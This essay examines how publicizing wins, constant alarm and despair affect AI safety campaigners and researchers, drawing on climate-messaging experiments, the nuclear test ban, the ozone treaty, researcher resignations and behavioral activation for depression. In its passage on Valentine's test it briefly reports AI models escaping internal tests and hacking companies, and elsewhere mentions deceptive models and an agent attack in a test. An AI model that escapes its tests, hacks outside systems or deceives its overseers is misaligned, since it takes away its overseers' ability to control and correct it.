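The experiments are better evidence about cause, but they found weaker effects. Across 33 attempts to raise hope, the average effect on engagement was 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who received a hopeful message would be more engaged than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A single experiment would need nearly 2,500 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

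The most common kind of hopeful message told people that society could deal with climate change, in some cases by describing recent policy changes. These messages are about the closest thing in this research to a press release about SB 53. Their average effect was 0.05, which Geiger and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. This gives little support to the idea that such news inspires the public or makes it complacent.

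Two other approaches looked more promising. Messages telling people how they could personally contribute had a borderline effect of 0.18, and longer experiences, such as a training program or a computer simulation, had an effect of 0.49. Each figure comes from only two tests. The two tests of longer experiences also seem to have had no control group and only compared people before and after, so some of the change might have come from answering the same questions twice.

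Hope may not be what makes a message work. When Geiger and colleagues excluded one outlier, the messages that raised hope the most were no better at raising engagement. Someone planning an event for volunteers should therefore focus more on making sure they leave knowing what to do than on putting them in a good mood.

Only one of the 46 studies involved climate activists, and only three of the experiments followed up with participants later. This research can help a charity write to strangers, but it is a poor guide to what keeps alignment researchers working after several years.

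### Alarm and cheap actions

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that compared 11 approaches among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One approach used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Others included writing a letter to a child about one's climate efforts and making the problem feel closer to home. A control group read a passage of literature. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate fact on social media, and effort on a dull task. The task was to search through numbers for certain combinations, and each page a person finished, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

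Gloomy messages increased sharing by about 12 percentage points, far more than any other approach. On the dull task, no approach did better than the control group, and gloomy messages were among several that seemed to reduce the number of trees. They also lowered support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have planted less because they lost patience with the survey, rather than because fear discouraged them from working. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other approaches now seemed to increase planting. Improvement was also hard to detect because 53% of the control group finished all eight pages and couldn't do any more.

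The result on sharing is more robust, and it matters to anyone who measures an AI safety campaign by its reach, because a frightening post about superintelligence could spread widely without making readers more likely to call a legislator. Other appeals can also get people to share things. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that emphasizing social relevance, roughly why a story matters to people they know, worked best for getting them to share news articles.

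Experience and expertise don't seem to help much in predicting what will work. When academics tried to predict how the approaches in the 63-country experiment would affect tree planting by Americans, they did no better than simple rules such as "nothing will have any effect". Environmental agencies widely promote calculators that tell people their carbon footprint, yet Sinclair and colleagues found that this feedback didn't change behavior. AI safety campaigners who feel sure that hope or fear works on the public are probably overconfident.

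### Stories about campaigns that worked

The best recent evidence for publicizing wins comes from *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans and measured advocacy, such as signing petitions, writing to representatives and donating. One approach told people that the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, had helped to advance climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. It also told them that by taking action "you can boost your happiness and build deep connections with others", and asked them to write about such experiences.

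This approach raised public advocacy, such as joining a group's mailing list or committing to go to a march, by 10 percentage points over the control group, and political advocacy by 6 points. Both were the largest increases of any approach, though not clearly larger than those of the runner-up, which appealed to keeping America's natural treasures pure. Follow-up work suggested that the approach succeeded mainly by raising efficacy, but that it also needed the emotional part.

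Good news motivated people in this experiment but not in Hornsey and Fielding's, perhaps because the news was different. Hornsey and Fielding's participants learned that the problem was growing more slowly, while participants here learned that ordinary people had joined a campaign and changed a law, and that they could do the same today. The same event could be reported either as "AI just got safer," which leads people to think about how much progress has been made, or as "400 people wrote to the governor, and he signed," which gives them a reason to write another letter.

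The approach combined a success story, a promise of happiness and a writing exercise, so the effect of the success story alone is unknown. The approach was also less impressive when people had to do something more demanding. A patriotic appeal did best at getting people to write a letter that the researchers delivered, and the appeal to purity did best at raising real donations. Only a quarter of participants answered a survey two weeks later, too few to show whether any of the effects lasted.

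The win in the message didn't fully last either, because Congress cut back many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits in July 2025. A campaigner who relied on that story would have had to change it, much as someone who celebrated Anthropic's pledge to pause would have had to change theirs in February 2026.

### People who are already protesting

Most people in those experiments had little involvement in climate campaigns. *Emotional reactions to success and failure of collective action* (Tausch and Becker, 2013) followed 98 people in Germany during student protests against tuition fees. It surveyed them before and after the protests had led to both a success and a failure, asking how willing they were to take part in future.

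Pride in the success and anger at the failure both predicted more willingness to protest again. Prouder students came to believe more strongly that their group could get results, and that belief went with wanting to continue. Angry students wanted to continue whether or not that belief had grown. The finding about pride is close to what supporters of celebrating wins claim, and it comes from people working on a shared political cause. But the sample was small, at 98 students, and the study measured their intentions, not whether they protested again. It also didn't randomly assign students to feel proud.

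The finding about anger suggests that a defeat isn't always bad for a movement. A volunteer who watched Utah's AI bill die in the state Senate might work harder on the next one. Her response probably depends on how many defeats there have been and whether she still thinks the next attempt could succeed.

Tausch and colleagues (2011) argued in *Explaining radical group behavior* that people who support extreme tactics such as violence often have a low sense of efficacy. They surveyed 332 German students, 156 Muslims in India and 466 Muslims in Britain, and also distinguished anger from contempt. Becker and Tausch's *A dynamic model of engagement in normative and non-normative collective action* explains that an angry person wants the authorities to change course and can imagine making peace with them afterwards, whereas a contemptuous person has given up on them and feels less bound by the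 usual rules. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about efficacy when he warns about people who think they have nothing left to lose.

Later work looked at failure more directly. Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues stated their main conclusion in their paper's title, *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics*. Louis explained in PsyPost's *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters* that, in simulation studies, protesters' support for democracy was high overall but started to erode when authorities consistently ignored conventional protest. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024) modeled repeated failure in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, and concluded that some people drop out while others become more extreme.

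A movement that loses members this way can also lose public support if the people who stay adopt more alienating tactics. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) describes six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its members did things like block highways or vandalize property.

This gives AI safety groups a reason besides morale to mark interim wins. A member who has seen a letter campaign help pass a law has evidence that letters can work, so she has less reason to leave or turn to more drastic tactics. But the win has to be real. If a group celebrates a pledge and the company drops it a year later, its members could reasonably become more contemptuous than if nobody had mentioned the pledge.

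### The test ban and the quiet that followed

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and radioactive fallout drifted across the world. Scientists found strontium-90, a product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Women Strike for Peace campaigned to stop the tests. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

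American activism against nuclear weapons then faded for over a decade. The historian Paul Boyer described the change in "From Activism to Apathy" (1984). He cited polls in which 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959 and only 16% did in 1964. Boyer gave five reasons for the decline:

- People believed that the risk had fallen, partly because of the treaty.
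- The danger felt less immediate once the tests had moved underground.
- The government promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy.
- Nuclear strategy had become so technical that people left it to experts, and the theory of deterrence was comforting.
- The Vietnam War took over activists' attention.

The first two reasons support people who worry about complacency, because the danger of nuclear war hadn't gone away. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and its military chiefs had supported the treaty on condition that underground testing would continue vigorously. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

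The Vietnam War is the most obvious rival explanation, though its timing doesn't fit the early part of the decline. SANE and Women Strike for Peace both put much of their effort into opposing the war, and that shift wasn't complacency. But the poll figure had already collapsed in 1964, and American combat units didn't land in Vietnam until March 1965. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament also shrank in those years, even though Britain never sent troops to fight in Vietnam.

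Some of the relief may have been justified, too. The treaty ended most of the fallout, which many parents had marched against. After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington and Moscow also set up a direct line for their leaders to use in an emergency. And the poll asked people to choose the most urgent problem, so nuclear war could have ranked lower simply because civil rights had become more pressing.

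These explanations are hard to separate because so much happened between 1959 and 1964. I think the treaty deserves some of the credit, but not all of it.

More careful wording probably wouldn't have helped, also. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he called it a first step and told Americans that it was "not the millennium" and wouldn't eliminate the danger of war. A careful AI safety group would announce SB 53 in roughly the same way today. The public lost interest anyway. If the main cause was the disappearance of fallout, people would have relaxed however soberly Kennedy had described the treaty.

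The movement did recover. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. But for much of the time in between, the arms race went on without a mass movement to oppose it.

### The ozone treaty that kept getting stricter

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. Public interest then faded, while other uses of CFCs kept growing. By the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak. As with the test ban, a visible victory took away the public's reason to push for more, though much of the problem remained.

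The Montreal Protocol of 1987, by contrast, began as a weak treaty that governments later strengthened. It first required rich countries to cut their use of CFCs by only half by the end of the 1990s, and chlorine would have kept building up in the upper atmosphere. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC use completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. They have added other chemicals since, most recently in 2016.

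The treaty made this easier. It required governments to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. A year before each review, panels of experts had to report on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Governments could speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The new timetable then bound every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical was slower, because it took an amendment that each country had to ratify. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

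Reviews made it easier for governments to tighten the treaty, but scientific findings and a decision by DuPont gave them reasons to do so. In 1987 and 1988, scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica and that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

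A review can do little without such help, as the nuclear field shows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and its members hold a review conference every five years. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed document.

### Where AI risk fits

| | Test ban | Montreal Protocol | AI laws and pledges in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to keep pushing? | Volunteers and voters | Officials and scientists with a duty to meet | Small advocacy groups, lawmakers and some voters |
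| Was there a built-in next step? | Only a promise to keep negotiating | Yes, a review at least every four years | A few reporting duties and deadlines |
| Could people measure progress? | Fallout, but not the risk of war | Yes, ozone and chlorine | Reported incidents, but not the risk of losing control |

Before the test ban, many Americans opposed nuclear tests because of fallout in their children's milk. Similarly, many now distrust AI because of electricity bills and jobs. Laws that made data centers pay for their own power and funded retraining for laid-off workers could be good, but they could also end most of the public pressure on AI companies without reducing the risk of extinction. An AI safety group that builds its support on those complaints should expect to lose much of that support when the problems are fixed.

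The danger can also move out of sight, as it did when bomb tests went underground. If a company holds back a model from the public but keeps using it to build the next one, people may relax because they no longer see new releases. New York's requirement for regular summaries of the risks from internal use is valuable partly because it is the closest thing AI has to a way of detecting this hidden use.

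In other ways AI looks more like the ozone problem. A handful of companies build the most powerful systems, so regulators would have few firms to watch, and a rule that binds them all could suit a company that wants to slow down without losing to its rivals. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a huge chemical company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell besides AI, and nobody has developed a safe substitute for superintelligence.

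Measurement is an even bigger difference. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the emissions in the air even though nobody had reported them. AI has no equivalent measurement, so if reported incidents double next year, it could be because models have become more dangerous or because companies are reporting more honestly.

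Campaigners can still copy the idea of building a next step into the law. SB 53 has a modest one. A California agency must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice. A stronger version would require lawmakers to vote on the recommendations by a fixed date. Campaigners could then celebrate the law with less fear of complacency, because the next decision would come up even if the public had stopped worrying.

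An AI treaty would need much more frequent reviews than the ozone treaty. If governments had signed one with a four-year review on the day ChatGPT came out, the first review would only now be due.

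## What do despair and constant alarm do to judgement and conduct?

Alarm is useful because few people act against a danger that doesn't worry them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the post drew more than 115 million views. In a headline in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, the Center for AI Safety credited his resignation with bringing AI risk to public attention.

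Other insiders had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with Jan Leike, whose post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and drew about a million. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the gap, because most Americans had since turned against new data centers. Coxon's colleagues also publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

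Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then they repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's hundredfold lead over Sharma in views isn't evidence that his warning was better founded. The lead is also weak evidence of commitment, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen.

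Critics say AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. That criticism fits Coxon poorly, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also said he hadn't personally seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with rivals. He was warning about where the race was heading, so his account isn't evidence of a particular failure.

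Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote about more than AI in his letter. He warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and described how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to The New Indian Express. He planned to explore a poetry degree and practice "courageous speech". Coxon urged researchers to demand different conditions and said he was optimistic about coordination, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

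A resignation can express protest, loss of hope or both. Coxon's looks mostly like a protest, since he asked for something he thought people might get. Sharma may have lost hope of changing things from inside a company, or he may have thought he could do more good as a writer. Outsiders can't tell which from a public letter.

### An alarm that never stops rising

A warning that works once may wear people out if it is repeated for years. Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills to people in this community, argued in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that talk of AI risk may keep sounding more urgent while going round in a loop. He compared it to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. On his LessWrong profile, he writes that he realized in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive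 drug".

He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. He suspects that some people carry an early distress that they can express only as fear for the world. When others agree that everything is terrible, they briefly feel understood, but the distress remains, so they have to sound the alarm louder. He isn't attached to the details and admits that the theory is hard to test, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it. Frightening people makes sense when a house is on fire, because they can get out at once. If the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, fear will exhaust them without making them any safer.

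In June 2025, Valentine proposed that if the situation still felt basically the same by January 2028, the community should seriously rethink its focus on doom and work on a shared picture of a good future. He wanted people to discuss this in advance, much as an investor decides beforehand at what price to sell a falling share.

Commenters objected mostly to the date. One wrote that most people they knew with fairly short timelines expected the crucial period to be around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would prove few of them wrong. The arithmetic supports this. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving each year should think it 76% likely that it won't have arrived by January 2028 (0.9^2.6). If they started out thinking that view and a 1%-a-year view were equally likely to be right, 31 months without superintelligence should lower their confidence in the first view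 only from 50% to 44%.

Even a steady estimate of 10% a year can look like Valentine's loop. At that rate, she will always think superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive within about seven years. She could say "probably within seven years" in 2025, 2030 and 2035 without making a mistake. Only a long wait should make her doubt her estimate, because it implies a 12% chance of going 20 years without superintelligence.

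Valentine also asked whether the early date in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, was chosen to scare readers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. He added that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028. That counts a little against the loop, because his forecast had become less frightening. But Valentine had predicted that people would say AI was taking slightly longer and was still just around the corner, so the reply also fits Valentine's theory.

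Another commenter thought he had the order backwards and that people should relax more now and work hardest near the end. Someone else pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about timelines but not much evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

The test no longer applies, because the situation no longer feels much as it did in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal tests and hacked companies in July 2026. Mother Jones found that the feared date has also moved closer, whereas in a pure loop it would stay equally far off. The talk has also become more urgent. Coxon said many of his colleagues now talk about "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

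The break-ins justify a good deal of alarm, but Valentine could still be right about some of the people who feel it. A person can be correct about a danger and still overreact to each new piece of news because she is frightened. One check is to have people write down what they expect by a certain date and see whether they keep missing in the same direction. If what they fear repeatedly turns out milder or later than they predicted, fear is probably distorting their forecasts. Valentine thought that checking timelines this way would be slow and noisy, which is true with only a few forecasts coming due each year.

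### Trying hard and looking at failures

Effort might distort judgement even in people who feel no panic. In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Elias Schmied (2026) warns that work on AI risk may do harm. A bad law can make things worse, activists can turn people against their cause, and safety research can speed up AI development. He writes that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People therefore need to keep checking whether their work helps, but he argues that the harder they push toward a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it and the less room they have to step back. He concludes that, all else being equal, they should try less hard.

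The argument matters most when the chances of good and harm are nearly equal. A project with a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing as much harm is barely worth doing. If enthusiasm has inflated the estimate by three points, the real chance of doing good is 48%, so the project does harm on average and working twice as hard doubles that harm. The same error would hardly matter to a charity that is 95% sure its mosquito nets help. Holden Karnofsky, whom Schmied quotes, tends to think the odds in AI safety are worse than 51 to 49.

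A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to Schmied that a group can think clearly even if its members don't, as in court, where both lawyers argue for a conclusion they had before they started and the better argument can still win. Schmied was doubtful because nobody gets direct feedback on how their work affects the long-term future, whereas a company that misjudges its market may fail. The reader also objected that there is no neutral option, since a researcher who cuts her hours in case she is doing harm also gives up whatever good she was doing.

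Schmied doesn't say how much less people should work, and he accepts that the arguments for trying harder might be stronger overall. His central claim also needs better support. He says it is well known in psychology that people interpret evidence to suit their goals, but cites no study showing that people who work 70 hours a week on AI safety have worse judgement about it than people who work 40.

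What people look at all day could matter as much as how long they work. Dahlgren says in *Reasons for optimism in technical AI safety* that safety researchers spend their days imagining failures, surrounded by colleagues who share their worries, and that this makes it easy to become too pessimistic. For example, a researcher might read only the transcripts that a monitoring system flags. Serious misbehavior might appear in one transcript in 1,000 overall but in half of the ones she reads. Even if she knows the true rate, she may feel that models misbehave constantly.

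On reflection, Dahlgren thinks things are going pretty well. Her reasons are that the leading companies take safety seriously, a deceptive model makes a bad product, and the field has plenty of money and talent. She puts the chance that the technical side goes well at 60% or more. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra supports her point that deception makes a bad product. The Hugging Face attack supports it less, because the agents were in a test and no customer was using them. Having many applicants shows only that the work is popular, and they could all be working on the wrong problem.

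### Calm can mislead too

A calm person isn't necessarily a better judge. The academics who long dismissed AI risk were calm about it, but their calm wasn't evidence that AI was safe. Acting on fear can also mean giving up a lot. A researcher with unvested shares, a mortgage and friends at the office has strong reasons not to conclude that she should resign.

Some people may only look calm. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If he is right, outsiders who find those interviews reassuring are mistaking a careful public tone for what the speakers believe.

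Missing a real danger can also do far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, it makes sense to sound the alarm whenever the chance of danger is above about 1% (1/101), even though most alarms will then be false. Smoke detectors go off over burnt toast for roughly this reason, but after enough false alarms, people take the battery out. People who warn about AI therefore have to consider whether their audience will still listen after repeated warnings.

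Alarm about rivals deserves the same scrutiny as alarm about AI. Coxon told Axios that people in the industry can be excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this can serve as a justification for pressing ahead, The Free Press Journal reports. He said Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but think they have to build the technology themselves because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. The same fear can lead other people to quit.

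### Savings, studies and children

One commenter on Valentine's post suggested that pessimism can become an excuse to ignore problems such as overdue bills, which would hardly matter if the world were about to end. Reporters have found only a few people who changed their lives because they expect a catastrophe from AI.

The best-known case is Nate Soares, who told The Atlantic in 2025 that he didn't save for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* repeated this alongside a remark by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who also expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired. Despite the plural headline, the article named only Soares as having stopped saving. In late 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* reported that he hadn't paid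 into his retirement account for about ten years, so he stopped long before ChatGPT and recent alarm can't be the cause.

Business Insider asked six researchers about their finances. The table is based on the summary in Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*.

| Researcher | Stated risk | Retirement plans |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction over the next century unless humanity changes course | Still saves |
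| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Stopped contributing |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Not stated, but the risk has influenced major decisions |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
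| Andreas Kirsch | Considers extinction possible | Unchanged |

Someone with a high p(doom) can still have reason to save. In a simple economic model, a person divides her lifetime income between spending now and spending in old age, and her satisfaction in each period grows with the logarithm of what she spends. If her chance of reaching old age is s, she should save s/(1 + s) of her income. She would save 50% if she were certain to survive, and a 70% chance of doom would cut that by about half, to 23%. The model leaves out the possibility that she survives but finds it harder to get work, which is Gleave's reason for saving more.

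Alice Blair told Forbes in 2025 that she left MIT because she feared she might not live to graduate. Her fear did not make her give up, since she left to work on the problem. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that she became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, and by July 2026 she was a co-author of its newsletter. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who sympathized with leaving, gave a different reason. He thought AI might soon automate people's careers, so each year at college would take up one of the few years they had left to work.

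Evidence about decisions to have children is even thinner. Valentine says he hears people ask whether having children is ethical, but he doesn't say that anyone decided against it. Rambler's account of a Business Insider report describes a woman who fears an AI catastrophe, spends her savings and has frozen her eggs, though that also keeps open the option of having children. The same account describes a young safety researcher who gave up dating for his work and donates a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. The mothers in Vesti.bg's version of a CNN report already had children when they became frightened. One of them, a writer near Philadelphia, describes the worry as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind.

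Together, these reports describe one person who stopped paying into a retirement account, one who spent her savings and froze her eggs, one who left university and one who gave up dating. Journalists look for striking cases, and Business Insider warned that the six researchers in its article weren't necessarily representative. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many people in the field have made such choices.

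Some of these choices are also harder to undo than others. Someone who stops saving for three years can save more later, but a 38-year-old who puts off having children until 2030 may have waited too long.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had written online about existential risk from AI and reportedly carried a document naming other AI executives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over a couple of years. These details suggest that fear of AI was part of the motive, but they come from police allegations and press reports, not a court's findings. Two people arrested over a separate shooting at the house within 48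 hours reportedly had no connection to him.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others who follow AI closely also quickly condemned it. The people who cheered on social media were mostly outsiders, and Transformer connects their reaction to anger at unaccountable billionaires. So approval of the attack isn't a good measure of how many people fear extinction.

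Transformer argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a political movement that could give frightened people something to do. A young man who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might see violence as the lesser evil. But the article also notes that climate campaigners have warned the public for decades about how much is at stake, and oil executives haven't faced the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because climate campaigners rarely say that a handful of named people could kill everyone within a few years.

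A speaker can describe an extreme danger without suggesting an extreme response. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman later said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down. His estimate of the danger was common in the field, but the center objected to what he said people should do about it.

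Louis and colleagues' work on failed protests suggests that frightened people need lawful options with some chance of working. However, the suspect had already talked to members of a peaceful campaign group. If he carried out the attack, that contact wasn't enough to stop him, but we can't tell from one case how many other people such groups have steered away from violence.

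## What helps people keep working, and how well has it been tested?

Very few people who fear AI turn to violence. Far more often, a researcher sleeps badly, gets less done and wonders whether to quit, as nearly half of the respondents to Clearer Thinking's survey had. Remedies can address people's thoughts, behavior, relationships or working conditions.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Best evidence |
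|---|---|---|
| Behavioral activation (planned activity as a treatment for depression) | Behavior | Trials on other groups |
| A fixed routine for news | Behavior | Only proposed, though its proposer uses one |
| Choosing a useful level of fear | Thoughts | Reported by one person who worries about AI |
| Motives other than guilt | Thoughts | Only proposed |
| Talking to friends and family | Relationships | Reported by survey respondents |
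| Peer groups | Relationships and thoughts | Reported by participants, with no untreated group |
| Lighter workloads and better schedules | Working conditions | Trials on doctors |
| Longer contracts, cover for leave, reviews of finished work | Working conditions | Only proposed |

### Strain and illness

Someone who dreads Monday after a frightening model release but still enjoys dinner with friends is probably under ordinary strain. Doctors diagnose major depression when someone has had at least five of nine symptoms for most of two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest in nearly everything. The other symptoms include poor sleep, exhaustion, trouble concentrating and thoughts of death. A person whose symptoms last that long, or who can no longer function, should see a doctor even if she is sure AI is the cause. Anyone thinking about suicide needs urgent help that day, and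 a peer group or new habit can't replace that help.

Someone whose fears about AI are well founded can also be depressed, and they can get better without changing their mind about AI.

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that therapy, medication and talking to friends and family stood out when his team asked respondents what had helped most. People who had tried these were more likely to name them than people who had tried other methods were to name those methods. Respondents also advised newcomers to act on early signs, such as waking up stressed every day, rather than wait for a collapse. These reports are useful, but someone who recovers while seeing a therapist may credit the therapist with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

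### Acting before feeling like it

According to the summary in *Internet-Based Behavioral Activation for Depression*, behavioral activation is based on a 1970s theory that people become depressed when they do too little and get too little reward from what they do. For example, a person who feels low stops seeing her friends, feels worse alone at home, and then cancels more plans. The treatment is meant to improve her mood by first changing what she does.

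In the steps below, the ratings come from Greenberg's description and most of the rest from a trial by Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016), *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*:

1. She records what she does each day and how she feels.
2. She looks for habits that go with low mood, and for what sets them off. She may find that she reads about extinction in bed and then sleeps until noon.
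3. She lists things that she used to enjoy or that matter to her, and puts a few small ones in her calendar.
4. She predicts how much she will enjoy each one, does it whatever she predicted, and rates it afterwards. Greenberg says people usually enjoy it more than they expected.
5. She plans what to do when she starts brooding, such as phoning a friend.

Richards and colleagues randomly assigned 440 English adults with major depression to behavioral activation or cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to test the accuracy of their negative beliefs. Accredited therapists provided the CBT, while junior workers with no professional mental health qualification provided behavioral activation after five days of training. A year later, both groups averaged 8.4 on a 27-point scale of depression. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 1.5 points, within the 1.9-point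 margin the researchers had set in advance.

That trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either treatment helped, but other trials can. A Cochrane review of 53 trials, cited in *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* (Othman, Blekkenhorst and colleagues, 2026), found with moderate certainty that behavioral activation worked better than usual care in the short term. Othman and colleagues also analyzed six trials in which lay workers provided it, and found an average benefit of 0.28 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen treated person would be less depressed than a randomly chosen untreated one about 58% of the time. All six trials had a high risk of bias.

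Most respondents to Greenberg's survey weren't clinically depressed, so they might benefit less than the patients in these trials did. It's also unclear how well the treatment works for people whose troubles are real and lasting. *Efficacy and safety of behavioural activation on depression* looked at people with chronic physical illnesses and found a benefit too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Effect of behavioural activation for individuals with post-stroke depression* found a modest short-term benefit, but the trials again had a high risk of bias.

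Some of Greenberg's respondents described something similar to behavioral activation. They said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and that even small actions were more bearable than passive dread. This is plausible, but their accounts can't show that the work caused the relief. People often act when their worry is at its worst, and it tends to ease afterward whatever they do. Someone who already feels better may also find it easier to apply for a job, and the job brings colleagues and a salary, which could themselves reduce anxiety. Researchers could test this more fairly by offering a small project to anxious newcomers, randomly assigning half to start now and half in two months, and comparing the two groups' anxiety before the second group starts.

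Even if starting work helps, doing more of it may not. Behavioral activation adds rewarding activities to a life that has too few of them. A researcher who already spends 70 hours a week on AI safety is more likely to be missing activities outside work, such as singing in a choir.

### When the fear has good reasons behind it

A therapist treating anxiety with CBT may ask a patient to weigh the evidence for a fear. For example, the patient may think a friend no longer likes her because he hasn't replied to her message. When she lists the evidence for and against this, she often finds that her fear was exaggerated and feels calmer.

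Greenberg thinks reviewing the evidence is unhelpful for people who worry about extinction, because many have already studied it and concluded that the danger is serious. Asking them to go over it again may only remind them why they are afraid. I think the exercise could still help with narrower beliefs. A researcher whose 30% p(doom) is well founded may have very little reason to think that her colleagues despise her for taking Sunday off.

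Greenberg suggests that people who keep checking the news choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He subscribes to a service that sends him one general news story a day. People who work on AI need more than that, but once they trust their system to catch what matters, they can stop checking for the rest of the day.

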